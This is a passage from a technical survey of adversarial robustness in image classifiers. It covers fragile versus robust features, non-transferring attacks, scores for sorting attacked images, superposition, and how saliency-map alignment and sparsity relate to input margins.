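An adversarial attack may change a predictive pattern or exploit a flaw specific to one trained model. Knowing whether the attack works through the object or the background does not show which it does. A model-specific flaw matches nothing in the data and might disappear if the same network were trained again from a different random start. An attack that changes a predictive pattern is likely to mislead other models trained on the same data, while one that exploits such a flaw should mislead only the model that has it.

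### Useful patterns and fragile ones

Ilyas and colleagues define predictive patterns for a task with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. A pattern is a function f that gives each image a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over the data. It is robustly useful if it still helps after the worst change within the budget:

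E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

Suppose the average of y · f(x) is 0.5. If an attacker can lower it by 0.2 on every image, the average is still 0.3, so the pattern is robustly useful. If the attacker can lower it by 0.9, the average becomes −0.4 and the pattern points to the wrong class. The pattern is then useful but fragile, or "non-robust" in the paper's wording. The same pattern can be robust at a budget of 1/255 and fragile at 8/255.

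Nakkiran argues in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) that this definition is vacuous. For every robust pattern, there is another function that has the same value on all images in the data but different values on images very close to them, and the definition counts that function as a fragile pattern. Evidence for fragile patterns therefore has to come from experiments.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

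If fragile patterns help to predict the class, a network that can learn only from them should still do well on ordinary images. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues first rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training set. For each training image, they altered a randomly chosen image to match its feature vector and gave the altered image the training image's label. The remaining content of the random image could not help to predict that label, so a new network had to learn from whatever the model used for matching responded to.

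They built one training set with a standard model and another with a robust model, then trained new networks on each without adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with ResNet-50 networks and measured accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD attacks.

| Training | Unaltered images | Budget 3/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Images matched on a standard model | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
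| Images matched on a robust model | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial training on ordinary images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

The images matched on a standard model mostly look like the random starting images, so their labels seem wrong to a person. A network trained on them was still 81.5% accurate on real photographs. The images matched on a robust model made a network somewhat robust without adversarial training, so vulnerability depends partly on the data. Ilyas and colleagues got similar results when the new network had a different architecture from the matching model, so the images don't merely encode one model's weights.

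In another experiment, they attacked each training image until a standard network gave it a chosen wrong label, then recorded that label as correct. They trained new networks on these images alone and tested those networks on unaltered images with the true labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, wrong label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
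| Attacked images, wrong label fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gives stronger evidence than random labels. If it labels every attacked cat "deer", a network that learns to recognise the visible cats will call unaltered cats "deer" and fail the test, so any accuracy must come from the perturbations. With random labels, the visible animal has no relation to the label, but the attack can add a faint trace of a robust pattern, which could account for some of the accuracy.

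Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect with ten patterns from a robust linear classifier. A linear model that used only these patterns was 23.5% accurate on CIFAR-10 after training on the randomly labelled images, but 6.8% accurate, worse than guessing, after training on the images with fixed wrong labels. Robust patterns therefore explain part of the result for random labels, but Goh found no sign that they contribute to the result for fixed wrong labels.

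Fragile patterns could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on attacked images made with a ResNet-50 and labelled by the fixed rule. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images.

### Attacks that teach nothing about the class

Nakkiran showed that an attack can also succeed without changing anything that other networks use. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the network to attack, and ten more from different random starts. His attack minimises

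L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where f is the attacked network, t the wrong label, fᵢ the other ten networks and y the true label. The first term moves the attacked network towards the wrong label, while the second keeps the others on the right one.

He tested whether the resulting images fooled a newly trained ResNet-18, then repeated the training experiment with wrong labels assigned by a fixed rule. In the table, "true labels" is the new network's accuracy on ordinary test images, and "shifted labels" is how often it gave the wrong label that the rule assigns to the visible object.

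| Attack | Fools attacked network | Fools new network | True labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new network learned almost nothing from the non-transferring images except to give the visible objects the wrong labels. It learned to recognise both the visible objects and the patterns in the perturbations when trained on ordinary PGD images.

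Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns under any reasonable definition. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With pixel values of about −1 and 1, a simple linear classifier can withstand an ℓ∞ change of up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training images could be fooled on almost every test image by a change of 0.01. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. The fully trained network was probably vulnerable because memorising the wrong labels forces the scores to change very quickly between similar images.

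In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had never meant to exclude such flaws. They argued that repairing every flaw would not end adversarial vulnerability, because the fragile patterns would remain. Nakkiran's results don't contradict this, and both sides accept that adversarial examples of each kind exist. The remaining practical problem is telling which kind a given attack has produced.

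### Sorting individual attacked images

Crawford and colleagues (2026) developed a score for this purpose. For each network they attack, they train four more with the same architecture, data and procedure but different random starts. They average the class probabilities of these four networks and compare the average for the original image, p, with the average for the attacked image, q. The Jensen–Shannon distance between the two lists is

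JS(p, q) = √( ½ Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ/mₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ log₂(qₖ/mₖ) ),

where m is the average of p and q. It is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they have no class in common. Confident networks give larger distances, so the score divides by the average distance between unaltered images of the two classes involved:

JS_Δ = JS(p, q) / ρ.

For a cat that the attacked network now labels "dog", ρ is the average distance between ordinary cats and ordinary dogs. A score near 1 means the four networks' answers changed about as much as they would between an ordinary cat and an ordinary dog. A score near 0 means their answers hardly changed, so the attack probably exploited a flaw in the attacked network alone.

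The method assumes that networks from different random starts learn the same predictive patterns but have different flaws. Crawford and colleagues cite evidence that such networks end up with similar decision boundaries, but warn that the assumption may fail where training runs vary widely. When it fails, a useful pattern that only the attacked network learned would look like a flaw, or a weakness that comes from the shared architecture would look like a pattern in the data.

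#### Shares at each attack strength

The table gives results for ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 under a 100-step PGD attack aimed at a chosen wrong class. The last three columns give the share of successful attacks with scores below each threshold. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that favours weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much.

| Training | Budget | Accuracy under attack | Below 0.01 | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
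|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 51.4% | 64.3% |
| Standard | 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 32.3% | 39.6% |
| Standard | 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 10.4% | 14.5% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| SAM | 1/255 | 79.1% | 0.5% | 9.2% | 27.8% |
| SAM | 3/255 | 7.5% | 0.5% | 8.0% | 16.2% |
| SAM | 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| SAM | 8/255 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
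| Adversarial | 5/255 | 78.8% | 9.0% | 29.8% | 42.8% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 9.0% | 26.1% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2% | 7.5% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 3.5% |

On the standard network, nearly two-thirds of the successful attacks at 1/255 had scores below 0.10, but almost none did at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that exploiting a flaw often takes a smaller change than altering a predictive pattern, and that gradient attacks mostly alter patterns once the allowed change is large enough.

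The thresholds are strict, so not all of the remaining images are cases of changed patterns. Suppose the four networks' average probability for "cat" falls from 90% to 80%, with the rest assigned to "dog" in both cases. The distance is about 0.12. If ρ is 0.8, the score is 0.15, which is above every threshold in the table, even though the four networks still label the image "cat".

The score also applies to one attacked version of an image rather than to the original. PGD keeps changing the image after its label has changed. Suppose a flaw in one network allows a change of 1/255 to alter an image's label. The image may still get a high score at 8/255, because the larger perturbation also alters patterns that the other networks use. To find out why the original image is vulnerable, it would make more sense to score the smallest change that alters its label.

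#### Robust models and sharpness-aware training

At 5/255, 42.8% of the successful attacks on the adversarially trained network had low scores, compared with 14.5% for the standard network, but far fewer attacks on the adversarially trained network succeeded, and it was still 78.8% accurate. Both kinds of attack needed larger changes on this network, and its accuracy collapsed only at budgets large enough to alter the patterns it relied on. Crawford and colleagues estimated the smallest ℓ∞ change needed to alter those patterns by following the gradients of the four other networks until the attacked network's label changed. The average was 0.051, or about 13/255, compared with 0.013 for the standard network.

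For the network trained with SAM, the average was also 0.013. SAM reduced the share of low scores at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised accuracy under attack, but it did not make the predictive patterns harder to alter. These results suggest that SAM mainly removes flaws, rather than making networks learn more robust patterns as earlier work had suggested. This would explain why it helps only against small perturbations. The effect was stronger on SVHN, where SAM reduced the share of scores below 0.10 at 3/255 from 34.7% to 0.2%.

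The score also helps to explain why training on images matched to a robust model gave so little protection at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues argue that fragile patterns returned, because a network can build the robust patterns in the images out of fragile ones. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li and colleagues had found a similar lack of robustness and inferred that robust patterns in the data are not enough because part of the weakness lies in the model. If flaws in the model were responsible, most successful attacks should have low scores, but only 9.6% at 8/255 scored below 0.10.

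#### A simpler check with flips and crops

Crawford and colleagues also tested whether attacked images keep their wrong labels under the random changes used in training: horizontal flips, crops, small rotations and shifts in colour. A network trained with these changes should rely on patterns that survive them. They made one set of attacked images with ordinary PGD and another with Nakkiran's method, both with a budget of 16/255.

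After the random changes, 95.1% of the ordinary attacked images kept the attacker's label and 4.5% returned to the original one. Of the non-transferring images, 3.9% kept the attacker's label and 85.7% returned to the original. This check needs no extra networks, but it works only if training included such changes, and the result depends on how strong the changes are. The non-transferring images were an extreme case, because the attack was designed to keep other networks on the correct label. Images with low scores from an ordinary attack may be harder to distinguish with this check.

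#### Why the comparison networks matter

A test with different architectures could give different answers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared which parts of the input different classifiers were sensitive to under attack. The similarity was near zero for any pair that included a standard classifier but consistently positive between robust ones, and PGD examples transferred mainly among the robust classifiers. If the comparison networks had other architectures, an attack on a standard network might therefore seem to exploit a flaw when it actually altered a pattern that only similar networks learn.

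The training method matters too. Li and colleagues made CIFAR-10 images containing only a classifier's fragile patterns and used them to train networks in four ways: with labels, by contrasting images, by filling in hidden patches, and by removing noise. They measured how well a linear classifier could label images using each network's learned features, relative to a network trained the same way on ordinary images. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.307 for fragile patterns and 0.791 for robust ones. Adversarial examples transferred well between architectures trained with labels but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same.

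Li and colleagues therefore regard fragile patterns as shortcuts for one way of learning. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) treats it as an open philosophical question whether such patterns are real aspects of the world. For diagnosing a classifier trained with labels, it is enough that the patterns help predict labels on new images.

### Fragile patterns on the object itself

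In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon suggest that some fragile patterns are small pieces of larger features that people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. An attacker can alter such a piece with a small change that looks meaningless on its own.

They tested this by training networks on attacked images with wrong labels, so that only fragile patterns were useful. They then tested the networks on images matched to robust models, in which only robust patterns should help. If the two kinds of pattern had nothing in common, accuracy should have been at chance. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, accuracy was 21% to 23% with random wrong labels and 11% to 14% with fixed ones. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, it was 24% to 31% with random labels and 22% to 24% with fixed ones. The two kinds of pattern do seem to overlap, though the CIFAR-10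 result with fixed labels is only slightly above chance.

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found a more general connection between what makes standard networks accurate and what makes them vulnerable. For each class, they looked for the directions in pixel space along which the decision boundary bends most sharply on average across many images. Adding enough of one such direction to almost any CIFAR-10 picture made the network label it "frog". Viewed as an image, that direction was a pattern of faint diamond-shaped stripes that did not resemble a frog.

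They then reduced the images to their components along a limited number of these directions. The networks often kept most of their accuracy, and the directions along which the boundary was flattest contributed little to it. Adversarial perturbations lay largely along the same useful directions, and so did the gradient heatmaps of Simonyan and colleagues. When Jetley and colleagues restricted an attack to a smaller set of directions, it needed only a small change to the image if the set included the directions that the network used to classify images.

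Removing such directions therefore lowers accuracy and leaves other directions open to attack. Jetley and colleagues shrank ImageNet images to 100 pixels a side and enlarged them again before giving them to AlexNet. This lowered accuracy from 57.8% to 48.1% and the success rate of existing perturbations from 100% to 41.7%. When the perturbations were made ten times as large, which was still small compared with the images, they succeeded 88.3% of the time. These results concern directions shared by many images, so they do not explain why one image has a smaller input margin than another.

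### Interference between patterns

Another possible explanation is the way a network stores the patterns it has learned. A network can represent more patterns than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. If the direction for "whiskers" overlaps by 0.1 with those of 50 unrelated patterns, raising one of the 50 by 0.1 raises the reading for "whiskers" by only 0.01, but raising all 50 by that amount raises it by 0.5. This interference usually stays small because ordinary images activate few patterns at once, but an attacker can activate many together.

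*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks became more vulnerable as they packed more patterns into each dimension, but left it uncertain whether the same holds for real networks. Gorton and Lewis went further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained small networks to compress 100 patterns into 20 units and reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, with one marked exception. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

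For ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis relied on indirect evidence from sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activations as a combination of a few patterns. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated an average of 126 of the autoencoder's patterns, images from the one-step attack 128, and PGD images 351. Gorton and Lewis could not directly change the amount of superposition in these networks, so the experiments do not show that it causes their vulnerability.

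Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled superposition by adding a narrow layer just before the class scores. In a small linear network, where Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input, the most effective ℓ2 change for turning class j into class k is proportional to

Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j).

The difference in brackets also determines the feature-space margin. PGD perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted direction. When the narrow layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

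The prediction worked less consistently for vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. Stevinson and colleagues used overlaps between class weights to predict how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. The predictions' correlation with the actual effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but is not the only possible cause.

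Superposition blurs the distinction between patterns and flaws. The patterns that an attacker activates can be real regularities in the data, but their effect on the label comes from how a network packs them together. In the small networks, between 5% and 98% of attacks transferred, depending on how strongly correlations in the data forced networks to arrange their patterns alike. If the comparison networks in Crawford and colleagues' test share the same interference, an attack that exploits it will score high.

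### What a heatmap leaves open

A heatmap shows where the evidence for a label lies, but not whether the pattern there generalises to new images. Suppose an attack changes the label of two cat pictures, and both heatmaps are bright on the face. In one picture, the attack may have altered fine detail in the fur that other networks also use to recognise cats, while in the other it may have exploited a flaw unique to this network. Both heatmaps would score equally high when compared with an object mask, and both changes can look like noise. Distinguishing the two cases requires other evidence, such as the responses of other networks or the effect of flips and crops.

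Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on patterns people cannot see, an explanation cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. A heatmap of a standard network that makes sense to people may therefore leave out some of what the network uses.

Researchers can use linear probes to name some of the patterns that an attack changes. A probe is a linear classifier trained to detect a labelled concept, such as "sphere", from the activations of one layer. If an attack makes a model classify a lemon as a tomato, for example, the response of the "sphere" probe may rise in the last layer but not in the first. Probes can detect only concepts labelled in advance, so they miss fragile patterns that have no label. A probe may also respond to something that often appears with its concept rather than to the concept itself.

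## Reading heatmaps of adversarially trained models

On a standard network, a gradient heatmap usually looks like scattered dots. On an adversarially trained network, fewer pixels stand out, and the bright ones tend to follow the outline of the object. Adversarially trained networks also have larger input margins, so perhaps, on any one model, the images that most closely resemble their heatmaps are the hardest to attack.

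Testing this requires comparing images on the same model, because a difference between models does not explain a difference between images.

### A formula for alignment

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measured the resemblance between an image x and its gradient heatmap. They call it alignment and define it as

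α(x) = |x · ∇f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖₂,

where f is the score of the predicted class. The numerator is the sum of the gradient-times-input map, without its sign. Dividing by the length of the gradient removes the gradient's overall size, so α equals ‖x‖₂ · |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between the image and the gradient. It is largest when the heatmap is a copy of the image or its photographic negative.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the gradient is w everywhere and the ℓ2 input margin, as shown earlier, is |w · x + b| / ‖w‖₂. When b = 0, this margin equals the alignment.

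With a constant term, the margin is at most α(x) + |b| / ‖w‖₂, and alignment and margin can differ widely. Images A and B from the three-image example have weighted sums of 8.2 and 4.28, with a constant of −4 and a weight vector of length 2.28. Their alignments are 3.60 and 1.88, and their ℓ2 margins are 1.84 and 0.12. Alignment ranks the images correctly, but B has about half of A's alignment and a fifteenth of A's margin.

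Alignment also depends on how a program stores the pixels. In MNIST, the black background has the value 0, so it adds nothing to the numerator, even if the network relies on the absence of ink there. Many programs subtract the average brightness from every image before classification, which changes the alignment even though the picture looks the same.

### From linear models to neural networks

Like the linear classifier, a ReLU network without bias terms doubles every class score when every pixel value doubles. Any function f that scales this way satisfies f(x) = x · ∇f(x). Let g be the predicted class's score minus the next-highest score. Because g also scales this way, the first-order estimate of the ℓ2 input margin, g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖₂, exactly equals the alignment of the image with ∇g(x).

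Most real networks have bias terms, which add a remainder β to the lead. Etmann and colleagues prove that

g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖₂ ≤ |x · ∇g(x)| / ‖∇g(x)‖₂ + |β| / ‖∇g(x)‖₂.

Using the heatmap of a single class score instead of the lead adds another term to the bound, which grows with the angle between the gradients of the score and the lead. Because these are all upper bounds, low alignment with small extra terms implies a small estimated margin, but high alignment does not guarantee a large one.

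### Across models and across images

Etmann and colleagues added a penalty on steep loss gradients, λ‖∇L‖₂², to the training loss to get models of varying robustness. They trained 16 small networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with seven values of λ. For each model, they used three attacks to estimate input margins on 1,000 validation images.

| Comparison | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
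| Median alignment and median margin, across models | Rise together, then alignment levels off | Rise together |
| Alignment and first-order margin estimate, across images on one model | Strong correlation | No visible correlation |
| First-order estimate and margin found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, across images on one model | Strong correlation | Strong correlation |

The link between alignment and robustness therefore holds across models on both datasets, but across individual images only on MNIST. None of the ImageNet models showed the image-level link, so how closely an ImageNet photograph's heatmap resembles the photograph does not indicate whether it is harder to attack than others.

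The median alignment can rise without any such link because the formula takes an absolute value. On the ImageNet model that Etmann and colleagues plotted, x · ∇f(x) was negative about as often as positive, so the median alignment there measures how widely the values spread around zero. This spread was greater on more robust models.

The last row of the table matters more for diagnosis. The gradient's length, combined with the lead, helps identify the vulnerable ImageNet photographs, but both the alignment formula and the usual rescaling for display discard that length. The work on margin consistency found that the lead alone ranks images well by vulnerability on most robust models, so there is little reason to rank them by alignment instead.

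Etmann and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to how linear the networks are. On ImageNet, the part of the lead given by x · ∇g(x) grew from about 40% of the lead's typical size to almost 100% as the penalty increased. The penalty seems to have made these networks behave more like the linear example. On MNIST, this share started near 100% and fell below 50% at about the point where alignment levelled off. Etmann and colleagues used only one method of making networks robust, so the image-by-image result could differ after adversarial training.

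### Why the maps are sparse

A heatmap is sparse if most of its values are close to zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) traces the sparsity of these models' heatmaps to the attack used in training. As in the linear case, an ℓ∞ attacker with a small budget ε can lower a score f by about ε‖∇f‖₁, so training against this attacker acts like a penalty on the sum of the gradient's absolute values.

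ℓ1 penalties like this favour a few large values over many small ones. Suppose two classes differ by 1 in one pixel and by 0.8 in another, and a linear score has to differ by 1 between them. A weight of 1 on the first pixel alone does this with an ℓ1 norm of 1. Weights of 0.61 and 0.49 also do it, but their ℓ1 norm is 1.10. The second solution has the smaller ℓ2 norm, 0.78 against 1, so training against ℓ2 attacks creates no comparable pressure to leave pixels out.

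The proof covers two-class networks with one hidden ReLU layer. It assumes that the number of training examples and the width of the hidden layer grow without limit, while the attack budget and the weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) shrink to zero at matching rates. The trained networks then approach a classifier with the lowest achievable loss. Among all such classifiers, it has the smallest sum of average gradient norm and a measure of complexity. For ℓ∞ attacks, the gradient norm is the ℓ1 norm. The theorem concerns a variant of adversarial training that matches the original only for particular loss functions. Lunk and colleagues leave deep networks and more than two classes to future work.

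The larger models they measured were ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds and existing ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet. Adversarial training lowered the average ℓ1 norm of the gradients and raised the share of values below a fixed threshold, even at small budgets that reduced accuracy only slightly. Shrinking the whole gradient would also push more values below a fixed threshold, so Lunk and colleagues also measured Hoyer sparsity, which depends only on the ratio of the ℓ1 norm to the ℓ2 norm. Hoyer sparsity also rose with the training budget. It did not rise with weight decay or training against ℓ2 attacks, which is what the theory would predict.

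All of these figures are averages over many images, but the theory suggests how individual images might differ. According to Lunk and colleagues, the penalty pushes the gradient to zero at many data points and leaves sparse gradients at those near the decision boundary. In that idealised case, an image far from the boundary has a blank heatmap, and a heatmap with only a few bright pixels is a sign that the image is easy to attack, not that it is safe. Comparing sparsity with input margins on one trained model would show whether anything similar happens in practice.

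### From robustness to aligned gradients

Researchers call a model's gradients perceptually aligned if following them changes an image in ways people associate with the class. Altering the pixels to raise the score for "dog" gives a grainy version of the original picture on a standard network, but something that looks like a dog on an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training is not the only way to produce such gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its output over noisy copies of the input.

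Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain the effect by treating natural images as a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. A small change to an image has one part along the surface, which leads to other natural-looking images, and one part pointing off it. They prove that, for very small random noise, a model is insensitive to the off-surface part exactly to the extent that its gradient lies along the surface. If the gradient has a length of 3 along the surface and 4 off it, off-surface noise causes 16/25, or 64%, of the average squared change in the output.

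Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction. Srinivas and colleagues argue that it still turns the gradient towards the surface because a network needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell the classes apart, while sensitivity off the surface does not help it fit the training data.

They tested this with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using a second network to estimate the directions of the surface. As they strengthened the robust part of the training, sensitivity to off-surface noise fell first, while sensitivity along the surface stayed roughly constant. With still stronger training, sensitivity along the surface fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. To measure perceptual alignment, they compared each gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model would change the image to make it more typical of its class. The similarity rose, peaked at a moderate level of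 robustness and then declined, so even across models, the one least sensitive to change does not have the clearest maps.

The best possible classifier would have gradients only on the parts of an image that carry information about the class. To check whether robust models come closer to this, Srinivas and colleagues added an irrelevant letter "A" to images of MNIST digits. The standard network tolerated noise on the letter better than noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for the robust network.

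This seems to conflict with Moayeri and colleagues' finding that adversarially trained ResNets are less focused on the object than standard ones. The two results are compatible if the background of a photograph counts as information. Unlike the letter "A", which never helps to identify a digit, water helps to identify a ship. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that in a varied dataset every part of the image may be relevant to the class. A robust model's gradient can then cover the background and still be on the surface.

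### From aligned gradients to robustness

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reversed the experiment. They trained networks on unaltered images only, and added a penalty for each class k that is smallest when the gradient of its score points in the same direction as a target gradient:

1 − cos(∇fₖ(x), target for class k).

They tried four kinds of target. Three point from the image towards a representative of the class: an arbitrarily chosen training image, the average of all training images in the class, or the image's nearest neighbour in the class by pixel distance. The fourth comes from a diffusion model. The table gives accuracy for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

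| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Target: one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Target: class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Target: nearest neighbour | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Target: diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

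Every target made the network far more robust than standard training did, without training on attacked images. Increasing the penalty's weight improved both gradient alignment and robustness. On a vision transformer, however, the three simple targets gave only 14% to 15% accuracy under the ℓ2 attack, while the diffusion target gave 61.0%, compared with 43.0% for ℓ2 adversarial training.

These results are good evidence that shaping the gradients can cause robustness. They are weaker evidence that the gradients help because they show sensible reasons. With the one-image target, the penalty asks every picture's "dog" gradient to point towards the same arbitrarily chosen dog, so the target contains nothing about which parts of the picture at hand make it a dog. If the gradient matched the target rₖ − x exactly, in length as well as direction, each score would be

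fₖ(x) = −½‖x − rₖ‖₂² + constant,

and the lead of one class over another would be a linear function of the image. The trained networks are surely more complicated than this, but the penalty pushes them towards scores whose gradients change slowly from one image to the next. That alone makes the boundary harder to reach with a small step, whatever the gradients look like.

### Training on heatmaps

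*On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian, 2020) uses heatmaps in training more directly, replacing the compute-intensive attack in adversarial training with a heatmap prepared beforehand. The method shifts each training image by up to 8/255 against its heatmap, to weaken the evidence for the correct class. Early in training most of the shift is random, and the heatmap gradually determines more of it. Where a dataset came with object masks, the researchers used the mask as the heatmap, which slightly darkens the object and brightens the background.

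The table gives accuracy under a five-step PGD attack for ResNet-34 networks. CIFAR-10 has no masks, so the heatmaps came from another trained network. The CIFAR-10 heatmap figures are the best of several variants. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | Flower-17 with masks, 3/255 |
|---|---|---|
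| Standard | 0.3% | 34.2% |
| Random noise | 2.6% | 36.2% |
| Heatmaps or masks | 3.7% | 38.9% |
| PGD | 61.2% | 70.3% |
| PGD and random noise | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| PGD and heatmaps or masks | 62.7% | 75.0% |
| TRADES | 47.0% | 73.7% |
| TRADES and random noise | 60.1% | 74.0% |
| TRADES and heatmaps or masks | 63.5% | 77.2% |

Heatmaps alone did little better than random noise. The two were also close at a budget of 1/255 on CIFAR-10, with 63.3% for heatmaps and 61.2% for noise, compared with 47.7% for standard training. Combining heatmaps with a real attack added a few points and, on Tiny ImageNet and Flower-17, took roughly 50% to 70% of the training time that the attack alone needed. Five PGD steps make a fairly weak attack, so stronger attacks would probably lower all of these figures.

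The results depended heavily on which network produced the heatmaps. The 3.7% came from guided-backpropagation maps of an adversarially trained ResNet-10. Maps made in the same way from a standard ResNet-10 gave 0.0%, and at 1/255 they gave 10.9%, far below training without heatmaps. Mangla and colleagues conclude that better heatmaps give more robust models. The maps may instead have passed on some of the adversarially trained network's robustness, in which case their clarity would be a by-product.

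In *Explainability-Guided Defense*, Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026) use LIME, which hides parts of an image, records how the output changes and fits a linear model to the results. They flag a pixel or region as spurious if LIME rates it highly but a reference ResNet-50 does not support that rating, if the output is very sensitive to it, or if its rating varies widely when the image changes slightly. They then mask the flagged parts, penalise the gradient there, train on one-step adversarial examples and repeat the cycle.

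| ResNet-18 | Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One-step, 0.01 | 54.3% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | One-step, 0.03 | 22.0% | 50.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 0.01 | 44.1% | 71.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | One-step, 0.01 | 30.4% | 43.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | One-step, 0.03 | 11.4% | 24.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD, 0.01 | 23.1% | 42.0% |

The budgets of 0.01 and 0.03 are about 2.6/255 and 7.7/255. The gains are large, but one-step adversarial training improves robustness without any heatmap, and the comparison does not separate its effect from LIME's. Oddly, under the one-step attack at 0.01, the refined model averaged 87.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images degraded by noise, blur or weather effects, higher than its 72.6% on undamaged images. Such damage normally makes images harder to classify.

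Wang and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the smallest input change that fools the model, but they leave the flagged pixels out of the gradient norm, arguing that training has made those pixels' gradients small. An attacker can still use these pixels, because many small effects add up under an ℓ∞ attack.

### A better reason or a smoother function

A cleaner map could mean that the model bases its decision on better evidence, or only that its scores change more smoothly with the pixels. Some results support the first reading. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) ranks pixels by gradient size, then compares how well new models learn from only the highest-ranked pixels and from only the lowest-ranked. On SVHN, using the top and bottom 10% of pixels, small robust networks scored roughly 10 to 30 points better on this comparison than standard ones. The advantage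 grew with the perturbation budget used in adversarial training. On average, then, the bright pixels of a robust model carry more information about the class.

People's impressions are a poorer guide. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* reports that 65 graduate students looked at gradient maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and rated their trust in the classification from 1 to 5. The average was 2.02 for standard models and 3.08 for adversarially trained ones. But the plain gradient's score changed little in a test that removes the highest-ranked pixels first and measures how far accuracy falls. It went from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.22 to 0.21 on Fashion-MNIST.

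A third group of models had a blurring filter inside the adversarially trained network. Ratings of whether the heatmap gave enough information rose again, from 2.99 to 3.33, even though accuracy under attack fell slightly, from 54.3% to 53.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 67.7% to 66.8% on Fashion-MNIST.

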